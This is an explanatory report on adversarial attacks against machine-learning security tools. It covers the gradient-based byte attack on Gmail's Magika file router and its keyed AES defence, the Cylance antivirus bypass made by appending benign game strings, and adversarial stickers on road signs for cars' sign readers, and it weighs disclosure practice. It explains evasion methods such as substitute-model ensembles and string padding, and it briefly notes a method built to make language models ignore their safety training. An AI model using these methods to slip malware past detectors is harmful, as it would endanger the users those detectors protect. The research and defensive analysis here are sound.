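The software that opens the file sets the main limits on what an attacker can change. The recipient's operating system must pick the right program for the file, and that program must be able to read it. Changing one byte in the wrong place can make a document unreadable. An attacker must therefore alter only bytes that don't affect what the file does, such as those in comments and descriptive text. Nasr and colleagues found that most common binary formats have room for more than 1,000 such bytes near the start of the file.

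### Why this was a white-box attack

Google had published Magika's code and parameters, and Nasr and colleagues suspected that Gmail used the same parameters. They sent several files through Gmail and found that it behaved like the public version. An attacker could have made the same check, so the white-box setting was realistic against Gmail, although Fenaux and colleagues consider it unrealistic against most deployed systems.

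Fratantonio and colleagues warned in 2024 that attackers could use the open Magika model to find small changes to a file that would mislead it, though they thought it might be hard to do this automatically while keeping the file usable. They never presented Magika as robust. Gmail still added it to its existing routers because it was more accurate on many important file types, and came to depend on it for those types.

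The attack adapts Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a method that Nasr, Carlini and four other researchers had designed to find strings of text that make language models ignore their safety training. Bytes, like words, are discrete, so an attacker can't change one by a tiny fraction as in an attack on pixels. But the gradient still shows which bytes affect the model's output most and whether a higher or lower value would help the attack. The attack tries several replacements, keeps the best one and repeats.

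### Results against Magika

Nasr and colleagues used 1,130 files, ten for each of the 113 file types. They first ignored whether the altered files would still work. Changing fewer than three bytes was enough to fool Magika on more than half of the files, and changing five was enough 90% of the time. Five bytes is about 0.3% of the 1,536 bytes that Magika reads, which is in line with attacks on other models, though it is a tiny fraction of a file of several megabytes.

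Fratantonio and colleagues then required the files to stay valid and tested seven common formats: PDF, ZIP, Word, Excel, PNG images, JavaScript and Linux programs. This requirement evidently hindered the attack less than they had hoped. With 13 changed bytes, the attack succeeded 90% of the time. With no limit on the number of changed bytes, it succeeded on every format, though Office files needed the most changes.

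These figures measure how often Magika gave the wrong label, not how often malware would get through Gmail. Some wrong labels may be useless to an attacker. For example, a Word document labelled as a spreadsheet might still go to a scanner for Office files.

The 1,130 files also came from Magika's own test set. When Magika's designers took files from VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, they left out any that an antivirus engine had flagged, so most of the 1,130 were probably harmless. This shouldn't matter much for a model that only identifies file types, but the 90% is not a success rate for actual malware. Nasr and colleagues checked only the malicious files in their demonstration to confirm that they still did their damage.

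### The test on Gmail

Nasr and colleagues tested the whole system with one malicious PDF. They chose a sample that popular antivirus products missed, so that Gmail's signature check would be unlikely to recognise it. They also had to get the file past simple rules that Gmail applies alongside Magika, some of which would have sent it to the PDF scanner regardless of Magika's output. The file passed these rules and Magika misclassified it, so Gmail delivered the message to a second account they controlled.

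Getting past those rules made the file less convenient to open. It opened normally on Ubuntu 22, a version of Linux, but on some other systems the attacker would have had to persuade the recipient to help open it. This probably rules out many potential victims, although criminals do persuade people to open malicious files.

The test also lacks a comparison. Nasr and colleagues write that without the changes aimed at Magika, the file would have gone to the right scanner, which would have caught it, but they describe only the altered file's delivery. Sending the same PDF, prepared in the same way but without those changes, would have shown how much the changes contributed to the success. The comparison is especially important here because popular antivirus products had already missed this sample, and Gmail's PDF scanner might have missed it too.

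### Defences that an attacker can copy

Nasr and colleagues aimed to make Magika hard enough to fool that it would no longer be the weakest part of the system. They didn't try to make it immune to adversarial examples, which nobody has managed for neural networks in general.

They first gave Gmail a private model that differed from the public one. They assumed the attacker would know the design and training method and could collect similar files, but would not have the private model's parameters. The attacker would therefore have to use a transfer attack from a substitute model.

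The simplest option is to train Magika again. Training starts from random parameters and takes the files in random order, so each run produces a different model. Adversarial examples that changed ten bytes to fool one retrained model fooled another only 35% of the time. But an attacker can train several substitutes and look for changes that fool all of them. These changes are more likely to exploit something the substitutes share with the target. Adding even one substitute helped considerably, and with enough of them the attack was nearly as effective as the white-box version.

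The defender can also change the architecture, meaning the number, type and size of the network's layers. This made transfer harder for an attacker who had only the public model. The attacker then trained substitutes with many different architectures, which raised the success rate again. Nasr and colleagues note that even this couldn't guarantee success against a defender with a lot of computing power.

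Another idea was to hide which parts of the file the private model reads. If the model takes its three slices from secret positions, an attacker may change bytes that it never reads. This worked well against an attacker who used a single substitute. However, the secret positions were within a few hundred bytes of the usual ones, so an attacker could train many substitutes with guessed positions. With up to 4,096 substitutes, the attack's success rate rose above 90%. An attacker could reduce the work by sending test files to the real system and using the results to narrow down the positions.

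These three defences barely affect accuracy on ordinary files, but adversarial training does. Nasr and colleagues trained a private model on files with up to 5, 10 or 15 bytes altered to fool the public model. This helped against small changes, but attacks that changed more bytes than the training had allowed for succeeded nearly every time.

Accuracy on unaltered files was 99% without adversarial training, 97% when the training covered ten changed bytes, and below 90% when it covered fifteen. The drop from 99% to 97% triples the number of errors. If Gmail's traffic resembled the test files, this would mean two billion more wrong labels for every 100 billion files, and Magika handles hundreds of billions a week. A model below 90% would also lose most of its advantage over the older tools.

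The last of these attempts, similarity unpairing, came from earlier work by Sanghyun Hong and colleagues. Transfer attacks work because the gradients of two models tend to point in similar directions, so a change that misleads one is likely to mislead the other. Unpairing trains the public model to have different gradients from the private one. It minimises

L = L_xe(f_θ′(x), y) + λ · C_s

where f_θ′ is the public model, L_xe is its ordinary classification loss on a file x of type y, C_s measures how closely the two models' gradients align, and λ sets how much weight the alignment gets. The public model stays accurate but becomes a poor guide to the private one.

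The defense had little effect on accuracy and reduced the transfer of attacks from the public model. But an attacker who knew about it could train more models in the same way and attack them all together, which sharply reduced the number of bytes needed for a 90% success rate. Google had also already published the Magika parameters that Gmail was using, and anyone who had downloaded them could keep them, so a new public model would have achieved little unless Gmail also replaced its own.

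### A secret key in front of the model

An attacker can still build a model close enough to the private one under each of these defences. Nasr and colleagues turned to cryptography for a difference that an attacker couldn't approximate.

The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) is a widely used cipher. It takes a block of 16 bytes and a secret key and scrambles the block in a series of rounds. Each round substitutes bytes for other bytes, moves them around and mixes them together. Full AES uses at least ten rounds. Nasr and colleagues used one, and applied it to the file's bytes before they reached the model:

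(x₁, x₂, …, x₉₆) → (E_K(x₁), E_K(x₂), …, E_K(x₉₆)) → model → file type

Here x₁ to x₉₆ are the 16-byte blocks that make up Magika's 1,536 bytes, K is the secret key, and E_K is one round of AES with that key. The private model trains on the scrambled blocks and never receives the original bytes.

There is little reason to expect a change that fools a substitute trained with another key to also fool Gmail's model, because the real key turns the altered bytes into different values. An attacker could try many slice positions but cannot try every key, since an AES key has at least 2¹²⁸ possible values.

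The model can still learn to recognise file types because the key stays the same. If thousands of PDFs begin with the same 16 bytes, they will all begin with the same scrambled block, which the model can learn to recognise. Blocks that are nearly alike also stay somewhat similar after a single round. In standard AES, changing one byte affects four bytes after one round and all sixteen after two.

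This helps explain why Nasr and colleagues stopped at one round. More rounds significantly reduced accuracy, as did a version of the cipher in which each scrambled block also depends on the previous ones. The researchers suspect the method works here because file types differ so much, and they don't know whether it would work on a harder task.

To test the defence, the researchers gave the attacker 512 substitute models with different keys and looked for changes that fooled all of them. Even then, the attacker had to change 50 bytes to fool the protected model only 20% of the time. The AES round added less than a microsecond per file.

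Fratantonio and colleagues needed almost seven days to train Magika on one graphics card, so training 512 substitutes the same way would take nearly ten years. An attacker could probably do it much faster, because Magika was already very accurate after the first few of its 30 passes through the training data, and the attacker could rent many cards at once. A rich attacker could also train more than 512 models. The attacker in the test of hidden slice positions had up to 4,096, so the results for the two defences aren't directly comparable.

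Several kinds of attack can still defeat the keyed model. Anyone who obtains the parameters and the key can again run a white-box attack. An attacker without them can send many files to the real system and learn from how it responds, although on Gmail this would mean sending a lot of malware to Google, which scans for it. Adversarial examples from unrelated models might also transfer.

Large changes are a more awkward problem because altering enough bytes can cause errors even if the new values are random. Nasr and colleagues think that some of the mistakes they saw at high byte counts were ordinary classification errors like this, not successful transfers. The distinction helps explain how the defence works, but it makes no difference to someone who receives the malware. Attackers aren't really limited in how many bytes they can change, so the 20% figure shows that the attack has become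 much harder, but not that Magika is safe from anyone willing to change more than 50 bytes.

The design follows Kerckhoffs' principle, since Google can publish the method and keep only the key and the trained parameters secret. But the key is less convenient to replace than an ordinary password, because the model has learned what files look like under one key, and a new key would require training a new model.

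### From permission to publication

Nasr and colleagues got the Gmail team's permission before trying the attack on the live service, and they sent malware only to themselves. After testing the defences, they worked with Google's engineers to put the keyed model into Gmail. The Gmail team then fully approved publication. The paper came out in October 2025 and also appeared at the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security.

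The researchers released the code for the defence but withheld the code for the attack so that criminals couldn't use it in malware campaigns. Universities can request the attack code. The attack methods were already public, so a skilled attacker could probably rebuild the code. They would still have to work out how to alter each file format safely.

Nasr and colleagues write in their ethics statement that none of the attacks in the paper still work against Gmail. Elsewhere they call the attacks "unlikely to remain effective". This weaker claim is more consistent with the defence's 20% failure rate in the laboratory.

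Coordination was unusually easy in this case because everyone on the study worked at Google or Google DeepMind at the time, and seven of the ten had helped build Magika. An outsider could have reported the weakness, but could hardly have tested replacements with Gmail's engineers or checked that the fix was in place before publishing.

### Later work on Magika

The public version of Magika is still vulnerable to much simpler tricks. *How to better identify (weaponized) file formats* (Lagadec, 2025), a conference talk from the same month, describes a test with more than 1,000 malicious scripts. Magika reads only part of each file, and Lagadec exploited this with a simple alteration that made it label all of the scripts as plain text. He used no gradients, so a secret key meant to hinder gradient-based attacks is not an obvious defence against this trick. He tested the public tool and not Gmail,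 which has other checks.

Lagadec blames a deeper flaw in tools like Magika, which guess a file's type from its contents alone. Operating systems normally use the file extension, such as ".pdf", to choose which program opens a file. He proposes checking the extension first and then whether the contents match it, and has begun building this into a tool called ftguess. He says the tool is experimental and the approach won't solve every problem.

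He also gives an example of a wrong label harming an innocent user. A colleague reported that his company's system had blocked a legitimate file. It contained an ordinary text message in Base64, a common way of encoding data as letters and digits. Magika had mislabeled it as PowerShell, a scripting language for Windows, and the detector for malicious PowerShell had blocked it. Lagadec thinks Magika had learned to associate Base64 with PowerShell because so many PowerShell scripts contain it.

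Other security services could have similar problems. According to the abstract for Lagadec's Hack.lu talk, *How to better identify (weaponized) file formats with ftguess*, most malware analysis platforms use tools such as Magika to decide how to process a file. If the tool misidentifies the file, the analysis can miss what it really is.

Google has continued to develop the public model. Google's *Announcing Magika 1.0* (November 2025) reports support for more than 200 file types and over a million downloads a month. It covers speed, accuracy and new formats, but not resistance to attack.

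In *Fast And Accurate Text Content File Type Identification*, Nandan, Brautbar and Raff (2026) compared Magika 1.0.1 with a rival model they had built at CrowdStrike, a security company. On source code and other text files, Magika's average F1 was 0.91 and the rival's was 0.98. Magika scored only 0.63 on HTML files, though Fratantonio and colleagues had reported 0.94 for an earlier version tested on different files. The comparison somewhat favours the rival, because its training and test files came from the same collection. Still, if Magika makes this many mistakes on ordinary files, an attacker may sometimes get a file mislabelled without altering it. Gilmer and colleagues would call this the simplest attack.

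Nandan and colleagues didn't test either model against deliberate attacks. In the neighbouring field of file-fragment classification, where investigators identify pieces of damaged or deleted files, *Adversarial Shadows in Digital Forensics* (2026) found no standard benchmarks and little systematic research on attacks. No independent test of Gmail's keyed model seems to have appeared by October 2026, so the evidence for it still comes from its designers.

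### Whether Google should have published the model

Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that publishing Magika may have made attacks easier, but argue that it also lets researchers study realistic attacks and develop better defences. Magika's designers had invited such work, writing that they were "looking forward to seeing adversarial examples from the community."

Outsiders' findings support this argument better than the Gmail study does, because the study's researchers worked at Google and could presumably have obtained the parameters even if Magika had been secret. Outsiders could find problems by running Magika on their own computers, as Lagadec did, and as lebr0nli, a user of the code-sharing site GitHub, did in July 2024. *TGA file footer can be used to create adversarial examples* (lebr0nli, 2024) reported a working Linux program that Magika identified as an image with complete confidence.

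A maintainer replied that a newer version of Magika already identified the program correctly, and suggested adding the program to the project's tests. He also wrote that making Magika completely resistant to attack was "likely an impossible task". Openness gave the developers a free, well-documented warning more than a year before the Gmail study came out, but it didn't lead them to fix the general weakness, at least not in the public model.

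The case against publication is that it gave attackers the exact model that protected Gmail. They could fool it by changing about five bytes, or 13 if the file still had to work. If Gmail had used a private retrained copy, changing ten bytes would have succeeded only 35% of the time, unless the attackers trained more substitutes. With the exact router, they could also test files on their own computers and so avoid making flagged queries, the main measure Debenedetti and colleagues used for how difficult an attack is.

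Keeping Magika secret would have made attacks on the router slower and more expensive, though a determined attacker could still have collected files and trained a substitute. If Gmail had run a different model from the start, Magika's designers could have had most of the benefits of openness without making attacks easier. Publishing the tool was reasonable, but using the published parameters unchanged in a security system was much harder to justify, particularly after the designers had warned in print that attackers might exploit them.

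Gmail's private model is now separate from the public version of Magika. Nasr and colleagues conclude that if the private model has a defence like theirs, having the public version gives an attacker no advantage. That may be slightly too strong, because their attacker still benefited from knowing Magika's design and training method. The separation also has a drawback for outside researchers, who can no longer learn much about Gmail's defences by testing the public version.

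Google's *Magika*, the project's home page, lists the malware-analysis services VirusTotal and abuse.ch among the other organisations that have adopted the tool. An organisation that only downloads the public model gets parameters that attackers also have. To copy Gmail's defence, it would have to choose its own key and train its own model. Google has published the code for this but not its training data, although Nasr and colleagues promise to help others collect similar files.

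## The Cylance antivirus bypass of 2019

On 18 July 2019, the Sydney security firm Skylight Cyber published a way to make almost any malicious Windows program look safe to CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product for business computers. Its researchers copied text from a video game and added it to the malware. Skylight Cyber had not warned the vendor, BlackBerry Cylance, so customers had no fix when the bypass became public, unlike Gmail's users, who already had one when the attack on Magika became public.

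Cylance had built its business on machine learning. Vice's *Researchers Easily Trick Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus Into Thinking Malware Is 'Goodware'* (2019) reports that the company claimed to detect malicious files two years before their authors created them, and that BlackBerry had bought it that year for $1.4 billion. Adi Ashkenazy, Skylight Cyber's chief executive, worked on the bypass with his colleague Shahar Zini. He says in SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* that the analysis, the bypass and the write-up took them about a week.

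### How the product scored a file

Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) describes how the engine scored a program file without running it. The engine measured properties of the file, such as its date stamp and number of sections, and turned them into 7,000 numbers, called features. Three matrix multiplications then reduced the features to 256 numbers, then to another 256, and finally to one, the file's score. The product's log showed this score on a scale from −1000 for the most malicious files to +1000 for the most benign.

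A separate mechanism could override the score. It held a few dozen groups of known programs, and if a file's features were close enough to those of one group, the product treated the file as known to be good or bad.

Cylance had never published its model but shipped it with the product, so anyone who bought a copy could extract it. This made the attack white-box, like the attack on Magika. Ashkenazy and Zini could also score as many altered files as they liked on their own computers, without sending the vendor any flagged queries. They needed no gradients and said they were not AI experts.

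### Why the added text outweighed everything else

Many of the features depended on strings, runs of text inside a file such as menu labels and error messages. The engine looked up each string in a large table, and every match raised or lowered certain features. Anyone can add text to the end of a program file without changing what the program does. Most other properties are hard to change. Reducing the number of sections, for example, takes work specific to each program.

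A much simpler, invented model shows the effect. Let z be the sum of the evidence about a file, with malicious evidence negative and benign evidence positive, and let

score = tanh(z)

where tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. Suppose the suspicious features of a password-stealing program add up to −3, which gives it a score of −0.995. If each innocent string is worth +0.5, adding twelve of them raises z to +3 and the score to +0.995. The suspicious features are all still there, but the benign evidence now outweighs them.

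Ashkenazy and Zini found the right strings by an informed guess. One of the groups on the override list belonged to an online game. They suspected that the product had once blocked the game by mistake, and that Cylance had then retrained the main model to rate it as safe. If so, the model might give too much weight to the game's strings. They bought the game, added its strings to malware and found that the model did give them too much weight.

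The added text affected the main model's output, so deleting the game from the override list would not have fixed the problem. The researchers did not try to make malware match the game's entry on that list, which would have been much harder because the match depends on thousands of features. Skylight Cyber later wrote that text from many other games worked just as well, which suggests a fairly general bias. Ryan Permeh, Cylance's chief scientist, told Vice that the company might have "overestimated the goodness" of what its model had learned from benign files.

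### What the tests measured

Ashkenazy and Zini began with well-known hacking tools, including a slightly altered copy of Mimikatz, which is popular with criminals. They then tested the ten leading malware samples for May 2019 listed by the Center for Internet Security, a US non-profit, and all ten got past the product. For a larger test, they downloaded 384 malicious files from online collections.

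| Files | Score before | Score after | Share rated benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered Mimikatz | −852 | 999 | – |
| WannaCry ransomware | −1000 | 545 | – |
| 384 files, text added once | −920 on average | 630 on average | about 84% |
| The same files, text added several times | −920 on average | 750 on average | 88.54% |

The 88.54% represents 340 files, and the product still caught the other 44. Repeating the text probably helped because each match adjusted the features again.

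These scores are better evidence than the single delivered message in the Gmail test because they compare the same files with and without the added text. Skylight Cyber did not report how many of the 384 files the product caught without the added text, but it must have been nearly all of them. Their average score was −920 and the lowest possible score is −1000, so at most 8% of the files can have scored zero or higher.

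A good score would not help an attacker much if another part of the product stopped the malware when it ran. To check for this, Ashkenazy and Zini ran altered files on virtual machines protected by CylancePROTECT, which did not block them. Their post describes this check for the early tests on known malware and hacking tools, not for the full set of 384 files.

### The vendor's reply

BlackBerry Cylance (2019) confirmed the problem and promised an automatic fix within days. By 21 July, three days after publication, it had corrected the scoring on its own servers and said new software would reach customers' computers in the next few days.

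BlackBerry Cylance rejected the word "universal". It said that the technique bypassed one anti-malware component "in certain circumstances", and that the product had other protections, such as memory defence and script control. Skylight Cyber had used the word to mean that one fixed piece of text worked on almost any malicious program, whereas its earlier antivirus bypasses had needed separate work for each program. The method did have exceptions, since the product still caught 44 files. But BlackBerry Cylance did not say what the "certain circumstances" were, and the runs on virtual machines suggest that the other protections did not always help.

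BlackBerry Cylance announced three changes:

- **Tamper checks.** The parser, the part of the product that reads a file and extracts its features, would now look for signs of manipulation and stop them from affecting the score.
- **A stronger model.** The model would detect when some features had gained a disproportionate weight.
- **Fewer features.** The company removed those that were easiest to manipulate.

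The stronger model comes closest to addressing the cause, which was that enough benign evidence could cancel any amount of malicious evidence. It is unclear how far the model fixed this, because the company gave no measurements and didn't explain how the model detected the imbalance. Removing features also addresses part of the cause by making the model depend less on things an attacker can easily change, but it only helps if the remaining features are much harder to manipulate.

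The tamper checks mainly address this particular bypass. They don't change the model's weights and depend on recognising a manipulation. That is easy when someone has appended a block of game text to a program, but harder when the text is somewhere text normally belongs, such as the file's description.

Ashkenazy had predicted that the vendor could quickly release some kind of blacklist, which attackers would easily defeat. He thought a real repair would require choosing new features, relying much less on strings, retraining the model and testing it thoroughly. The announced changes went further than a blacklist, but the vendor did not say whether it had retrained the model. Permeh had expected retraining to be quick, but Ashkenazy doubted this because the bias towards games presumably prevented false alarms, and removing it could bring them back.

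The vendor then asked SE Labs, an independent testing organisation, to check the repair. SE Labs altered samples of widespread and damaging malware using Skylight Cyber's technique and others that an attacker might reasonably try. According to BlackBerry Cylance's summary, the updated product detected every altered file. This is better evidence than the vendor's word alone, but the summary does not give the number of samples, describe the additional techniques, or report whether the updated product blocked more legitimate programs, the most likely drawback of the repair.

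Cylance's fix may not have reached all users. On 7 September, seven weeks after publication, Skylight Cyber wrote that the bypass still worked on Cylance's home edition. Cylance had told the researchers that it had fixed the business edition, but they had no way to check.

### A flaw with no easy solution

The CERT Coordination Center published the public warning *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (VU#489481) on 1 August 2019. The warning gives two success rates for the bypass, about 85% from Skylight Cyber and 50% from the vendor's internal tests, without explaining the difference. The centre considered the attacker's effort low regardless of the rate. Even unskilled attackers could use the method, because they only had to add text to malware they already had.

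The centre saw the flaw as an example of a broader weakness in machine learning and did not expect an easy solution. It thought the patch should stop the specific strings from working and make similar tricks harder to find. But it judged that the remaining features "almost certainly provide adequate freedom for tampering."

The centre stated this confidently, even though it was arguing by analogy from attacks on neural networks that recognise faces or guide self-driving cars. It acknowledged that it knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of files would hinder attackers. The later attack on Magika provided some evidence, but Magika identifies file types, and a malware detector uses different information.

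It advised against relying on any single detector. Customers could have a mail server or web proxy check files as well, and developers of security products should keep using signatures and fixed rules alongside machine learning. Skylight Cyber made similar recommendations. Permeh told Vice that CylancePROTECT already used signatures and rules but gave the machine learning precedence, which would explain why the signatures and rules did not prevent the bypass.

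In March 2020 the CERT Coordination Center published a more general warning about neural networks trained in the usual way, by gradient descent. It knew of no specific practical solution for these either, and recommended adversarial training alongside other defences. The usual form of adversarial training would probably have done little for Cylance, because it prepares a model only for small changes. Skylight Cyber's final selection of game text was about 60 kilobytes, thousands of times the size of the changes that fooled Magika.

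### Publishing without notice

Ashkenazy told SearchSecurity that he and Zini had not contacted the vendor because they "did not consider this to be a software vulnerability, rather a passive bypass". He added that they wanted to test the belief that machine learning could protect a computer on its own, and had picked Cylance only as a respected product that was easy to obtain.

The distinction between a bypass and a vulnerability has a serious argument behind it. NVIDIA, the chip maker, has made a version of this argument about CVE identifiers, the numbers security teams use to track known software flaws. It argues that a weakness in a model should get a CVE identifier only if the model has failed at its intended task in a way that violates a security property, and the problem is specific enough for the identifier to help users find and fix it. In NVIDIA's view, most attacks on models don't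 meet these conditions because they would work on any model.

The Cylance bypass seems to pass this test. The product was meant to detect malware and had stopped doing so, and the problem lay in one vendor's model, which the vendor could update. BlackBerry Cylance itself called the problem a vulnerability. That is enough to make it one under the CVE rules quoted in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020), although the CERT Coordination Center's warning lists no CVE identifier.

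Spring and colleagues also write that security researchers usually tell a vendor about an attack before publishing it, while machine learning researchers tend to publish without warning anyone, which they call a "zero notification paradigm". Skylight Cyber worked in security but followed the machine learning custom. It could have made its broader point about "pure AI" products just as well a few weeks later, after warning Cylance.

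In July the researchers did not name the game or release the list of strings, so that Cylance could fix the problem before criminals exploited it. After publishing, they gave the company the technical details. Withholding the name and the list probably hindered unskilled attackers more than skilled ones. The post explained where the weakness was and how the researchers had found it, so a competent attacker could have repeated their week of work, while someone who only knew how to add text to a file would still have needed the list.

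On 7 September, Skylight Cyber released the game's name and the list in the same update that reported the home edition as still vulnerable. This release is harder to defend than the July post because the reason for withholding the list still applied to home users, and unskilled attackers now had the part they had been missing. The vendor had already had seven weeks to act, but its customers could do little about the delay.

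The published criticism was of Skylight Cyber's July disclosure. *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'* (Loeb, 2019) called it "completely irresponsible" and said the firm had gained attention but lost credibility. Loeb argued that giving notice avoids the appearance of a conflict of interest, such as betting on a fall in the vendor's share price, though he did not accuse the firm of this. The risk to customers is a stronger objection. They spent at least three days with a publicly described weakness and no fix. Since the vendor could correct its servers that quickly, even two weeks' notice might have spared business customers most of the exposure. BlackBerry Cylance responded more mildly than Loeb, encouraging researchers to contact it directly.

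### Whether criminals used it

There seem to be no reports of criminals using the game's text against Cylance's products. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, includes the case, and PromptRiskDB's copy of the entry, *Bypassing Cylance's AI Malware Detection*, labels it an "exercise". The lack of reports is only weak evidence that nobody tried, because a victim whose antivirus rated a file as safe may never learn why.

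Criminals used a similar idea a few months later. Trend Micro's *Trickbot, Emotet Use Text About Trump to Evade Detection* (2020) describes samples of Trickbot and Emotet, two families of banking malware, that contained text from news articles about Donald Trump. One Trickbot sample had the text in fields that normally hold the program's name and description. Vitali Kremez, one of the researchers who reported the Trickbot samples, said the "goodware" strings were meant to get past machine learning detectors, and compared the technique to the Cylance bypass. Skylight Cyber's larger test had also included both families, according to SecurityWeek's *BlackBerry Cylance Downplays, Patches Antivirus Bypass*.

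The resemblance does not show that the criminals got the idea from Skylight Cyber. They used news text instead of the game's strings, and Trend Micro's account contains no evidence that they were targeting Cylance. When samples with news text about the coronavirus appeared in March 2020, TechRadar reported that nobody yet knew whether the added text helped the criminals.

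## Altered road signs and driver-assistance systems

An attacker who alters a road sign controls only its surface, whereas one who alters a file controls every byte the classifier reads. Printing shifts the colours a little, and a camera in a moving car then photographs the sign from many distances and angles, in bright sun or at dusk. These variations can remove the effect of faint pixel changes that fool a model on an image file. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues, 2019) mentions that some researchers had therefore concluded that attacks on physical objects were not a threat.

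The change can be visible, though, because drivers are used to signs that are faded, scratched or covered in stickers.

*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) found evidence in websites or manuals that at least 13 of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States have cars with sign-reading cameras. A neural network detects signs in the camera's video and labels them. The car shows the result to the driver, and some cars, such as Tesla's, can also react to it. A hiding attack makes the system miss a real sign, while an appearing attack makes it report a sign that isn't there.

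### Optimising over many views

Attackers deal with changing conditions by simulating them. Athalye and colleagues introduced the usual method, expectation over transformation, in 2017. As Morgulis and colleagues describe it, the attacker looks for an altered image x̃ that solves

min E_t [ L(t(x̃), ỹ) ]  subject to  E_t [ d(t(x̃), t(x)) ] < ε

Here x is the plain sign, ỹ is the wrong label the attacker wants, and t is one simulated view of the sign, for example from the left in poor light. The loss L is low when the model outputs ỹ, and d measures how different the altered sign looks from the plain one. E_t is the average over many randomly chosen views, so the attacker optimises the average result rather than the result for any single picture.

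Suppose the model outputs the wrong label whenever the loss is below 1. One pattern has a loss of 0.1 from straight ahead, 2.5 from the side and 2.8 at dusk, an average of 1.8. Another has losses of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 in the same views, an average of 0.8. The method selects the second pattern, which works in all three views, even though the first is the stronger attack on a single image.

The simulation covers only the conditions the attacker thought to include. The attacker also needs a model to optimise against. Car makers keep theirs secret, so all the attacks on production cars described here are transfer attacks.

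### The 2019 test on a real car

Morgulis and colleagues, of Harman International's automotive security unit, believed they were the first to fool a commercial classifier with a physical adversarial example. They trained their own classifiers on German speed-limit signs and built altered signs that these classifiers misread. They generated 32 new random views at each of 3,000 optimisation steps, or 96,000 in total. They kept the changes to the signs grey so that the changes could pass for wear or sun damage.

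The researchers expected fewer than 5% of the signs to transfer to a real car, and printing hundreds of full-size signs would have been expensive. So they showed about 1,500 candidates on a television screen, photographed the screen from different positions and ran a different classifier on the photographs. This left about 100 signs, from which they chose a smaller set to print.

Researchers put printed signs around a test track in Israel's Negev desert and drove a car past them for several laps at 30 to 70 km/h. About 40% of the signs fooled the car's sign reader, and did so on almost every lap.

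The 40% success rate includes signs that made the system freeze for about a minute. Morgulis and colleagues counted these freezes as successes, although they could not explain them, and counted a sign as a failure if the car ignored it. The rate also covers only signs that had already passed two rounds of selection, but an attacker who can select signs the same way needs only one that works. The test used a single car, and they recorded the output of its sign reader, not any change in how the car drove.

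### Four commercial cars

Wang and colleagues tested hiding attacks on four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They do not reveal which cars they used, but list five candidates: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. One car read only stop signs, two read only speed limit signs, and one read both.

Wang and colleagues chose the three published hiding attacks that had already transferred between models in physical tests: RP2 (2018), SIB (2019) and FTE (2022). None had public code, so they rebuilt all three with advice from the original researchers. The rebuilt attacks did about as well as the originals on academic models, or better. They optimised each attack on two substitute models and printed the results as stickers for a stop sign and a 25 mph speed-limit sign. On the empty roof of a car park, they drove each car towards the signs at 5 mph,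 three times per combination.

| Car | Sign | Combinations of attack and substitute that hid the sign |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Stop | 0 of 6 |
| C2 | Stop | 2 of 6 |
| C2 | Speed limit | 0 of 6 |
| C3 | Speed limit | 0 of 6 |
| C4 | Speed limit | 0 of 6 |

Two of the 30 combinations (6.67%) worked. The original papers reported an average success rate of 51.6% for transfer between models. FTE had also fooled an unnamed production car in its original paper, but it fooled none of these four.

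However, the two stickers that worked, one RP2 and one SIB, hid the stop sign from C2 on all three passes, even though RP2's original paper had reported a transfer rate of only 18.9%. So a commercial system from a leading brand can be easier to fool than an academic model. Wang and colleagues could not tell why, because they had no access to the software.

Three passes are too few to rule out a moderately successful attack, since one that works on 30% of passes would fail all three about a third of the time. Wang and colleagues also estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold in the US in 2023. That seems too high, since they counted all the cars sold by five brands after testing one model from each of four brands.

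### How memory changes the outcome

Wang and colleagues think that the results were so low partly because the cars keep detected signs in memory. To test this, they showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove the car past the sign's position. C2, C3 and C4 kept the sign in memory every time until they had passed that position, whereas ordinary object tracking keeps a detection for about three seconds at most. C1 never kept the sign in memory.

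Suppose a car's camera takes 20 frames a second and a stop sign is in view for four seconds, or 80 frames. Suppose also that once the car detects a sign in one frame, it keeps that sign on the display until it has passed it. An attack that hides the stop sign in 79 frames still fails, because the car detects the sign in the remaining frame. But if the car mistakes a poster for a stop sign in a single frame, a false sign that might otherwise appear for a twentieth of a second stays on the display until the car has passed the poster.

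Real systems may need more than one frame. The experiment established only that one second was enough for three of the cars. Wang and colleagues therefore divide the approach to a sign into m windows, each just long enough for the car to memorise what it reads. If f₁ to f_m are the attack's chances of success in each window, then

P(real sign stays hidden) = f₁ · f₂ · … · f_m

P(false sign appears) = 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)…(1 − f_m)

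An attack that works half the time in each of five windows has about a 3% chance of hiding a real sign, but a 97% chance of making a false one appear. Academic papers usually average the success rate over all frames, which would give 50% in both cases.

Wang and colleagues applied the first formula to new outdoor measurements of the three hiding attacks on academic models, taken at 25 to 35 mph. All figures are percentages.

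| Attack | White-box: frames fooled | White-box: sign stays hidden | Transfer: frames fooled | Transfer: sign stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8 | 6.6 | 42.6 | 14.5 |
| SIB | 87.1 | 45.1 | 38.9 | 12.4 |
| FTE | 47.5 | 5.2 | 35.7 | 11.0 |

An attack can fail if it is weak over a single stretch of road. In the white-box test, RP2 fooled the model in nearly every frame beyond 20 metres, but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres. SIB also has an appearing version, which by the formulas has an 87.6% chance of success in the white-box test and a 64.2% chance in the transfer test.

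These estimates probably understate how well hiding attacks work, because multiplying the chances treats the windows as independent. A sticker that fools the camera at 20 metres in a certain light may well fool it at 15 metres too. In the car tests, every combination either worked on all three passes or failed on all three, which suggests success depends more on the sticker and the car than on luck.

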